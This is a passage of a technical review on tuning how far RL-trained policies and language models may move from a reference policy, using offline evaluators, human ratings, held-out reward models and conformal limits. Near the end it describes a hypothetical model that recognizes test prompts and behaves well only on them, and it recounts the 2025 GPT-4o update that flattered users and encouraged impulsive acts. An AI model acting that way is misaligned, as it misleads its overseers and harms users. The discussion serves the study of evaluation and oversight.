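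With FQE, the rank correlation between estimated and actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning and CRR. It stayed low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, and so did the correlation across all three algorithms together. Paine and colleagues conclude that offline selection is feasible if the developer uses an algorithm that stays near the logged behaviour, re-estimates values with FQE, and ranks policies by their value in the starting states.

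These results are encouraging for choices such as network size, but less helpful for choosing how far a policy may stray from the log, because the ranking failed for the algorithm that strayed most. One of the paper's measures also assumes some access to the truth. It is the gap in performance between the best policy overall and the best of the five policies with the highest estimates. This gap was often close to zero for behaviour cloning and CRR, but a developer would need to run all five policies to find out which one is best.

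### An evaluator with settings of its own

FQE also needs a network size, a learning rate and a length of training. Paine and colleagues used default values and found that rankings depended little on the length of training, but they left open how to choose these settings in general. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation" because a developer must tune the evaluator before using it to tune the training algorithm.

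Their solution starts from a consistency condition. The value of the best possible policy, Q*, must equal, on average, the immediate reward plus γ times the best value in the next state. Testing a candidate Q by the average squared gap between the two sides in the logged data penalizes even a correct function when outcomes are random. If an action leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its correct value is 0.5, yet every logged example shows a squared gap of 0.25.

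Averaging the outcomes of similar steps before comparing them with Q would remove this error, but it requires a definition of "similar". Zhang and Jiang build on the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), which compares candidates in pairs. For each pair, it groups logged steps whose values are nearly equal under both candidates, averages the outcomes within each group, and measures how far each candidate's values are from those averages. A candidate's score is its largest distance across all its pairings.

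The only setting left to choose is the width of the groups. Very narrow groups contain a single step each, so nothing averages out, and very wide groups mix unlike situations. Both raise the measured error, so Zhang and Jiang try several widths and keep the one with the lowest error. On some Atari games, BVFT chose well with a twentieth of the data that FQE required. It did worse on tasks with continuous actions, where the candidates' value functions were poor. For those tasks, Zhang and Jiang run several evaluators with different settings and use a variant of the tournament to choose among the results.

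### When a log can be large enough

If Q* is among the candidates and the log covers every state and action, BVFT is guaranteed, with enough data, to give zero error only to Q*. The number of groups depends on how finely the method divides the values, not on the number of states, so a log of moderate size can be enough even for a complex environment. But the coverage condition is hard to meet, and algorithms need conservatism mainly because the log leaves gaps.

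Without such conditions, offline selection can require an enormous log. Suppose an episode consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions and only one sequence of answers earns a reward. The logged decisions were made at random, and the developer must choose between two policies that each follow a fixed sequence, one of them the rewarded sequence. A given sequence appears about once in a million episodes, so a log of 10,000 episodes has only about a 2 percent chance of containing either policy's sequence. If it contains neither, the developer has to guess which policy is better.

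In the worst case, choosing between policies is about as hard as measuring their returns, because any reliable method of choosing can also be used to measure. Someone could use the method to compare a policy with an imaginary option whose return is set at the midpoint of the possible range. The result would show which half of the range contains the policy's return, and the next comparison could split that half. Ten such comparisons would locate the return to within a thousandth of the original range. If measuring the return takes a million episodes, choosing therefore can't generally take far fewer.

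The requirement is much lower for policies close to the logged one. If the logging policy makes the same decision as the candidate 90 percent of the time, about 12 percent of its episodes match the candidate's whole sequence of decisions, so 1,000 episodes contain about 120 examples. This agrees with what Paine and colleagues found in practice.

### Two algorithms tuned with and without the environment

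Jeong and colleagues directly tested the choice of a conservatism setting. Their algorithm, CBOP, estimates returns with ensembles of learned models and subtracts λ standard deviations (ψ in the paper). They tried λ = 0.5, 2, 3 and 5 on simulated robots and chose among them by online returns. They then checked whether FQE would have made the same choices. In the table, "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from that policy's whole training history, and "full-replay" data from training that continued to expert level.

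| Robot and data | Best λ in the environment | λ ranked first by FQE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah, full-replay | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d, full-replay | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |

With four candidates, a correlation of 0.8 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. FQE picked the best λ in four of the six cases. In the first miss, the chosen λ scored 72.4 instead of 74.3, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. In the second, it scored 89.3 instead of 107.8, still far above the 39.8 of the policies that produced the data. Both times the chosen λ was too pessimistic, which is safer than being too optimistic.

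This is good evidence that a log can narrow down λ. But the check left out the third robot and half the datasets, and every candidate had a λ of at least 0.5. Without pessimism, a closely related method failed to learn useful policies on 11 of 18 datasets. Jeong and colleagues did not test whether FQE would have recognized those failures.

In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) report results with and without online tuning. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment, then alters it to make the policy do badly while still fitting the logged data. The weight on these adversarial changes sets how conservative the algorithm is. They tried three configurations of this weight and the length of the simulated episodes. For the offline version, they chose the configuration whose own value estimates were lowest and most stable, and retrained it with five new random seeds.

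The first two rows of the table give their published totals. Each of the other rows adds up their results for a single configuration across all the datasets, counting runs that diverged as zero.

| How the configuration was chosen | 12 locomotion datasets | 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the environment, for each dataset | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| Offline rule, for each dataset | 785.5 | 37.8 |
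| Long episodes, adversarial, everywhere | 740.1 | 35.0 |
| Long episodes, not adversarial, everywhere | 684.2 | 45.8 |
| Short episodes, adversarial, everywhere | 562.3 | 18.4 |

On the locomotion tasks, the offline rule improved on the best fixed configuration by about half as much as online tuning did. In the mazes, it did worse than turning the adversarial changes off.

The online totals come from the same runs that Rigter and colleagues used to pick the winners, so luck could have raised them. This can be checked on the six locomotion datasets where both methods picked the same configuration, and there is little sign of it there, since the original runs totalled 512.9 and the new ones 519.0. The offline rule's lower total came from the other six, where it chose differently and scored 266.5 against 313.3 for online tuning. Some of that difference may still be luck, because nobody reran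 the online winners on those datasets.

The offline version also used some information from the environment. Rigter and colleagues put the configuration without adversarial changes on the list because it had worked well on some datasets. Their preference for low estimates is only a heuristic. Zhang and Jiang compare BVFT with a common rule that does the opposite, ranking candidates by the highest average estimate.

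### Letting the user adjust the setting

Swazinna and colleagues argue that closeness to the old policy is the one setting a developer can't realistically tune offline, because choosing it would require "knowing when the evaluation method itself cannot be trusted any more". An evaluator fitted to the log becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the log, and its estimates alone don't show when they have become too unreliable to use. CBOP's results weaken this claim for a few cautious candidates, but the humanoid results support it for policies that can move far from the log.

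They add that any evaluator more accurate than the one inside the training algorithm should replace it. That doesn't rule out using a separate evaluator. In Paine's experiments, FQE was more accurate than the training estimates even though it had no extra data, and it would probably lose this advantage if a policy were optimized against it.

Their own algorithm, LION, postpones the choice until the policy is in use. The policy takes an extra input f between 0 and 1 (λ in the paper), and training maximizes

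f · (predicted reward) − (1 − f) · (squared distance from the old policy's action)

Training draws f at random, mostly near the two ends, so a single network learns policies ranging from imitation at f = 0 to free optimization at f = 1. The operator can then adjust f without retraining, starting at 0, raising it in steps of 0.05 and returning to the previous value as soon as performance drops.

Swazinna and colleagues tested LION on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant. As f increased, performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell. On 13 of the datasets, the best f matched or beat the best existing algorithm. They applied the stepwise procedure to three datasets, where it stopped at f = 1.0, 0.2 and 0.35. LION earned higher returns than two other methods tuned the same way. One of them, MOPO, needs a separately trained policy for each setting. Small changes in MOPO's setting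 could produce very different behaviour, so the first drop in performance was a poor guide to its best setting.

LION relies on the true objective to find the peak, because the operator watches real returns at every step. The operator must try nine settings to reach f = 0.35 and see the drop at 0.40. The method makes these trials safer because they begin with familiar behaviour and the operator can undo a bad step at once. Noise can still end the search too early. If a step raises the true return by the standard error of each measurement, the new measurement will still be lower than the previous one 24 percent of the time.

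### Counting the trials

Researchers who do use online trials can at least report how many they used. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, examines whether conclusions about algorithms would change with fewer or more online evaluations than the original paper used. In one case, the preference between the algorithms CRR and BREMEN reversed with eight or more evaluations.

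Such reversals happen because a larger budget favours algorithms whose results vary more between settings. Suppose one algorithm's policies have an average return of 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and another's average 60 with a standard deviation of 15. If the returns are normally distributed and each trial measures a return exactly, the best policy found has these expected returns:

| Settings tried | Steady algorithm | Variable algorithm |
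|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 77.1 | 81.4 |

A developer who can run only one trial should use the first algorithm, while a developer who can run eight trials should use the second. A paper that reports only the result after extensive tuning would lead both developers to choose the second.

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) turns this idea into a fuller protocol. It distinguishes four tasks that papers often treat as one: deploying a single policy untested, choosing among policies by trials before deployment, choosing among them after deployment, and continuing to train on new data. Many papers that claim to be offline in effect choose policies by trials before deployment, with no stated limit on the number of trials.

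They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each of its settings. Otherwise researchers can use different ranges for different tasks, which amounts to proposing a new method for each task. For ReBRAC, one of the stronger algorithms, the weight on imitating the log ranges from 0.0005 to 1, so we can infer little about how conservative a policy is from the algorithm's name alone.

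Their protocol trains 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the range, then repeatedly takes a group of eight. For each group, a search procedure runs one policy for one episode at a time, favouring policies that look promising or that it has seldom tried. After each episode, the protocol records the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. This gives a curve of performance against the number of episodes instead of a single score.

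No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC came first at some budget on five of them, and another algorithm, IQL, did so on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, three algorithms that learn a model of the environment (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth of ten and never beat behaviour cloning at any budget. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion. Jackson and colleagues combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new algorithm, which beat ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets and lost to it at every budget on one. On the other two, neither was better at every budget.

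More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. The cause was distractor policies, Jackson and colleagues' term for policies with a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always scores 80, and six others score 100 a third of the time and 50 otherwise, for an average of 67. After one episode each, the chance that at least one of the six has scored 100 and looks best is 91 percent. With only one such rival, the chance is 33 percent. Developers who can run only a few episodes should therefore compare fewer policies.

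### What carries over to language models

Budget curves would suit language models. A paper that proposes a new penalty could report model quality with one default β, with the best of two values and with the best of eight, using the same range of β on every task. Readers could then look up the result for the number of human evaluations they can run. Distractors would matter here too, because a model that often answers poorly but occasionally answers very well can win a comparison based on a few answers.

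A setting that users can adjust also transfers easily. Best-of-N already has one in N, and a KL-penalized model can have one in principle. If π* is the optimal policy for a coefficient β, then

π₀^(1−w) · π*^w ∝ π₀ · exp( w·r/β )

so mixing the two models with weight w gives the optimal policy for a coefficient of β/w. With w = 0.5, the mixture behaves as if β were twice as large. The identity holds for the probabilities of whole answers, and mixing the models token by token only approximates it.

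The signal to stop is harder to transfer to chatbots. A plant operator can read fuel consumption and wear from instruments, but chatbot users may like the flaw that the restraint is supposed to limit, as Ziegler's labelers liked copied sentences.

FQE offers little for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because it amounts to training another reward model on the same data. There is no next state, so the target in step 2 is just the recorded reward, and FQE fits a function to past ratings and averages its scores over the new model's answers. Such a model can share the first one's errors, as Mukobi and colleagues found with their held-out reward model.

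Another difference is that offline benchmarks record the true reward for every logged action, so their estimates go wrong mainly where the log has gaps. Human ratings can be wrong even about familiar answers, such as padded ones. Success at choosing λ for a simulated robot is therefore only weak evidence that a similar method could choose β.

Multi-step agents, such as those that write and test software, resemble the original problem more closely. Their logs can include outcomes that a program has checked, and FQE could use these to estimate how well a new policy would do. But the coverage problem is much worse in tasks with hundreds of decisions, so the estimates would be most useful for policies that change only a few of the logged decisions.

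## Held-out human checks and calibrated limits

Chatbot developers have no log of true outcomes for ranking policies, but they can pay people to judge a small number of answers. They can use those judgements to choose a setting or to check one already chosen. Choosing and checking need separate samples, because a winning setting's scores on the sample used to choose it overstate how good it is. How much developers learn depends on how large a difference they need to detect and on whether the judges make the same errors as the proxy.

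### A curve drawn by people

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human judges instead of a gold model to measure the rise and fall of quality. They trained a series of models to summarize Reddit posts against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL coefficient. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with those the original posters had written.

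In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, people's preference for the summaries fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones.

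A peak near the 99th percentile is plausible because the reward model was trained partly on human-written summaries, few of which scored higher. A developer could use that percentile as a stopping rule without collecting any labels. But it comes from one reward model on one task, and a reward model with a different flaw could fail well below it.

The most strongly optimized model, about 250 nats from the reference policy, wrote nearly the same summary for every post. In its summaries, a man curious about gymnastics and a landlord with a broken fridge both "stubbornly postponees" something, and most ended in a plea such as "pls halp". Anyone who read ten of them would have rejected the model. Developers need large samples only to detect the smaller differences nearer the peak.

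For three other policies trained against this reward model, the divergence was 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving β multiplied it by five. A developer who tests only a few values of β could easily miss the peak.

The final models used β = 0.05 and ended 14 and 18 nats from the reference policy, but they were trained with newer reward models. Stiennon and colleagues had trained these reward models on additional labels, including about 8,300 comparisons of summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats. Because the new reward models had learned from summaries much further from the reference policy, their peaks probably lay at different distances. A human curve applies only to the reward model it was measured with, so a developer who retrains the reward model has to measure the curve again.

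Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care with their labelers because the team's previous project had rewarded copied sentences. They trained the labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and compared the labelers' choices with their own. Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). Most batches also included comparisons between the starting model's summaries and the human-written ones, so that the team could detect a change in the labelers' standards if the usual result changed.

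These labelers still liked long summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. Controlling for length lowered the preference for the larger model from 70 to 65 percent. The reward model exaggerated the labelers' preference for length. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about three quarters of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time. A human check can expose bias that the reward model added, but not the judges' own bias. For this reason Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labelers who trained it.

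### One set of ratings for every N

Nakano and colleagues describe a way to estimate the quality of best-of-N at many values of N from a single set of rated answers. A developer samples m answers to a question, ranks them by proxy reward and gives each a second score, such as a human rating. For any N up to m, the estimate is the average second score of the answer with the highest proxy reward in each possible group of N answers drawn from the m.

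There is no need to list the groups. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom comes top of a group only if the other N−1 members all rank below it. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, this happens in C(i−1, N−1) of the C(m, N) groups, so

estimated quality of best-of-N = Σ [ C(i−1, N−1) / C(m, N) ] · (second score of answer i)

where the sum runs from i = N to m. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples.

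Suppose four answers, in order of rising proxy reward, have human ratings of 3, 5, 6 and 4. For N = 2, the weights on these ratings are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives a weighted average of 4.83. The same calculation gives 4.5 for both N = 1 and N = 3, and 4.0 for N = 4, so the estimated peak is at N = 2. HedgeTune searches for the peak of the same curve.

Nakano and colleagues used scores from a validation reward model, which cost almost nothing, so they aimed to avoid wasting sampled answers. With human ratings, the ratings are the main expense. A developer who cares about a single N can sample N answers, have people rate only the winner, and repeat. The estimator instead needs ratings for all m answers and, as with HedgeTune, few of them contribute much to the estimate when N is large. If m is large, 1,000 ratings are about as informative as 440 ratings of actual winners at N = 4, 120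 at N = 16 and 30 at N = 64. The estimator is therefore well suited only to small values of N, and it gives no estimate beyond N = m.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the start of the curve before any optimization takes place. They use items that at least two people have rated, and approximate the gain in human-rated quality as

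gain ≈ A·√KL + B·KL

The coefficient A is √2 times the covariance between quality and proxy reward, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. B describes how the curve begins to bend. The curve has the same shape as Gao's best-of-N law, with a negative B corresponding to the term that lowers quality.

On summaries, translations and stories, Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 percent of the items and predicted the curve on the rest more accurately than with A alone. But they checked the forecast only up to a divergence of 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 reaches 0.19. When they ran DPO training and scored the results with a reward model, the gain was about half of what idealized optimization would achieve at the same divergence. They also warn that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off, not that it will eventually fall. A developer can use the forecast to help decide whether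 a proxy is worth optimizing at all, but not to decide where to stop.

### What a comparison costs

Suppose people compare a model's answers with the reference policy's, and the model's true win rate is p. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from 50 percent if the number of comparisons is

n = [ ( 1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)) ) / (p − 0.5) ]²

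Telling 55 percent from 50 percent takes about 780 comparisons, and telling 52 percent from 50 percent takes about 4,900. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback, paid crowd workers $0.25 for each pair, which took them about a minute. The table uses that price. Its last two columns are for a developer who tests ten checkpoints and divides the 5 percent error rate among them to keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent.

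| True win rate | Comparisons, one checkpoint | Cost | Comparisons for each of ten checkpoints | Cost of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | $50 | 330 | $830 |
| 55% | 780 | $195 | 1,330 | $3,300 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $1,225 | 8,300 | $20,800 |

Doctors or programmers would charge far more per judgement than crowd workers did in 2023. Careless judgements also raise the cost. If people choose at random in a quarter of comparisons, a true 55 percent preference shows up as 53.75 percent, and detecting it takes about 1,390 comparisons instead of 780. Agreement may also fall as models improve. When two labelers compared a pair of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger model, they agreed 71 percent of the time if the model had only imitated human summaries and 60 percent of the time after reinforcement learning. The second figure has a margin of error of about six points.

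Comparing two checkpoints' answers directly takes fewer comparisons than comparing each checkpoint with the reference policy. If one checkpoint wins 50 percent of the time against the reference and the other wins 55 percent, telling them apart takes about 1,560 comparisons for each, or 3,130 in total. In a direct comparison, the better one should win about 55 percent of the time, and 780 comparisons are enough.

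No affordable check will find the exact peak, but a developer doesn't need to find it. Suppose that quality follows Gao's best-of-N law and that the policy at the peak wins 60 percent of comparisons against the reference. A policy 20 percent past the peak distance still wins 59.6 percent. Distinguishing the two would take about 120,000 comparisons, and the difference hardly matters. A policy at twice the peak distance wins only 50 percent, and 190 comparisons with the better policy would reveal that drop. It therefore makes sense to test three or four widely spaced settings, keep the best, and spend the remaining money on fresh comparisons for that setting.

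### A second reward model as the judge

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard having people compare snapshots from a training run as the rigorous test, but say it is slow and expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they split their preference data, as Mukobi and colleagues later did, and trained one reward model to optimize against and a second to score the policies throughout training. Their KL coefficient was only 0.001, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary, so the length of training was the main limit on optimization.

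The two scores agreed closely at first. Later they diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones. The gap shows that the first model has begun to score outputs too highly, but their quality may still be improving. A developer who uses this method to decide when to stop training should wait until the second score peaks.

The gap opens at different distances on different datasets. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeated the exercise with best-of-N on two public preference datasets. A gap appeared only at high N on HH-RLHF, but was significant from about N = 4 on SHP.

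Like Mukobi's held-out model, the second model misses any error that both halves of the data share. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason, and their project contains an example. They collected harmlessness data by asking crowd workers to pick the more harmful of two answers, so the reward models learned what to avoid but little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A random split leaves the same gap in both halves, so the second model would probably have scored these answers highly too.

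A developer can make the second model more independent by training it on different raters' choices, or on choices made under different instructions. New comparisons of the latest policy's answers also help, and Bai and colleagues collected such comparisons to retrain their reward models. But comparisons used for training can no longer serve as a held-out check.

### Stopping by the truth

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much it would help to know exactly where to stop, in a setting where the true answers were available. They fine-tuned a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. The weak labels are the proxy. A score called performance gap recovered is 0 percent if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it does as well as it would have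 with correct labels.

The strong model began to imitate its supervisor's mistakes before it had gone through the training data once, so this was not ordinary memorization of repeated examples. On language tasks, stopping training when the model scored best against the true answers recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the weak labels to choose when to stop. A developer with only the weak labels would therefore have obtained about a third of the benefit. Burns and colleagues describe using the true answers to decide when to stop as cheating, and say that it "does not constitute a valid method".

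They also found that changing the training loss can make the stopping point less important. When the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor, using true labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop improved results by 15 points. With a loss that reinforces the strong model's own confident predictions, that advantage fell to about 5 points.

Later work has not supplied a usable stopping rule. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, when data are abundant, some early stopping time gives good results, but it offers no guarantee for training to convergence. That stopping time depends on the strength and frequency of the signals in the data, which a developer would not know. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) instead improves the labels and the questions. Discarding doubtful labels alone can leave too few hard questions, and the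 strong model then does badly on such questions.

### From a tolerated risk to a limit

Developers usually have to state their caution as a KL budget or a penalty weight, and then find out by trial and error what risk it produces. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the risk. The developer states a tolerance α, for example that at most 5 percent of answers may contain a false claim, and the method calculates how far a new policy may depart from an old one:

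1. Take a safe policy π₀ whose rate of violations is at most α. Collect its answers and label each one as a violation or not.
2. Train an optimized policy π by any method.
3. For a cap c (β in the paper), define a limited policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to min( π(y|x), c·π₀(y|x) ). A very small c gives back the safe policy, and a very large c gives the optimized one.
4. Estimate the limited policy's violation rate from the labels already collected, weighting each answer by how much more often the limited policy would give it. Add one imaginary answer that counts as a violation and carries the largest weight any answer could have.
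5. Start with the smallest c and raise it in steps. Stop when the estimate exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.
6. To produce an answer in use, draw one from π and accept it with probability min(1, c·π₀/π). If it is rejected, draw again.

The last step, rejection sampling, lets the developer change α later without retraining either policy. Drawing from π₀ takes fewer attempts when c is small.

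Prinster and colleagues can prove a guarantee for the policy that the search selects because of the imaginary violation and the fixed order of the search. It would be simpler to estimate the risk of every candidate and deploy the most aggressive one that looks safe, but the winner's curse would then make the chosen candidate look safer than it is.

Suppose that a medical assistant gives either general advice, which contains a false claim 1 percent of the time, or specific advice, which does so 10 percent of the time. The developer sets α at 5 percent. If the labels reflect the true rates exactly, the method gives these results:

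| Policy | Cap c | Share of specific advice | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | — | 10% | 1.9% |
| Limited, 100 labels | 0.55 | 22% | 2.9% |
| Limited, 1,000 labels | 1.34 | 40% | 4.6% |
| Optimized | — | 80% | 8.2% |

With more labels, the imaginary violation counts for less and the policy can move further from the safe policy. At c = 1.34, specific advice becomes four times as common as under the safe policy, because the capped probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. The simple rule based on a failure rate would have allowed a factor of only 2.6 (5 divided by 1.9), because it treats every additional answer as potentially bad, whereas the labels here show that most specific advice is sound. The less restrictive policy takes more computation, about three draws for each accepted answer.

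### What the guarantee covers

With violations scored as 1 and other answers as 0, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

where ε is the average proportion by which the chosen cap would change if one labeled example were replaced by another. If α is 5 percent and ε is 1 percent, the limit is 5.95 percent. It applies on average over prompts and over possible sets of labels, so the rate may be higher for one kind of question or after an unlucky sample. The proof also assumes exact weights. These are too costly to compute after several rounds of training, and the experiments use approximations.

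The number of labels limits how far the policy can move, because even if none of n labeled answers is a violation, the estimate is about w/(n + w), where w is the largest weight. With 1,000 labels, a tolerance of 5 percent lets no answer become more than about 53 times as likely as it was under the safe policy. A tolerance of 1 percent allows a factor of about 10, and a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 allows essentially no change. By comparison, a model that has moved 10 nats from the reference policy typically gives answers about 22,000 times as likely as they were under that policy. The method therefore suits moderate risks and modest changes better than rare disasters or long training runs.

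Prinster and colleagues report three experiments in the main paper:

- In medical question answering, they tested a related method that deletes doubtful claims from finished answers by setting a confidence threshold. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. No policy was being limited here.
- In active learning, where a program chooses which records to learn from next, they limited the choice so that at most 20 percent of the records would break an artificial constraint. The method met that target on three datasets, and prediction error was sometimes lower than without the limit.
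- In a synthetic version of protein design, they repeatedly trained a 14-million-parameter language model to propose better sequences. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon became infeasible. Control kept the rate near the chosen level, and tolerances above 60 percent gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The third experiment is the closest to training a chatbot, but the model was tiny, and a 60 percent failure rate is acceptable only where failures do little harm. None of the three experiments limits optimization in a large language model trained on human preferences.

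The method depends on accurate labels for the safe policy's outputs. If labelers notice only half of the false claims, a recorded rate of 5 percent means a true rate of 10 percent. If they miss more false claims in confident, specific answers, the error grows as the cap rises. If the safe policy is too risky, the search should fail at its first step, but the method then falls back on that same policy. If users begin to ask different questions, the developer has to collect new labels. Even if all assumptions hold, the method selects the loosest limit that the tolerance permits, and quality may have peaked at a tighter one.

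Any of these checks can also mislead if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose a lightly optimized model gives flawed answers in 4 percent of conversations and recognizes no tests, while a strongly optimized one gives them in 10 percent but recognizes 80 percent of test prompts and answers those well. The test will show 4 percent for the first model and 2 percent for the second, so the developer will choose the worse one, and collecting more ratings will only increase confidence in that choice. Test prompts drawn from real conversations are harder to recognize than prompts written for testing. Avoiding recognition matters even more for conformal policy control, because the policy's probabilities on the labeled prompts have to match its behaviour in use.

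### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

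The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the tests. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning optimized whichever reward was easiest to raise.

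Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

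OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B tests ran in real users' conversations, so the model had no artificial test to recognize. But the measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model to earn. Those ratings were therefore a poor held-out check on that reward, and a larger test would have measured the same approval more precisely. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

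OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases because of qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy evaluations. It doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't estimate how many good releases the new policy would delay.
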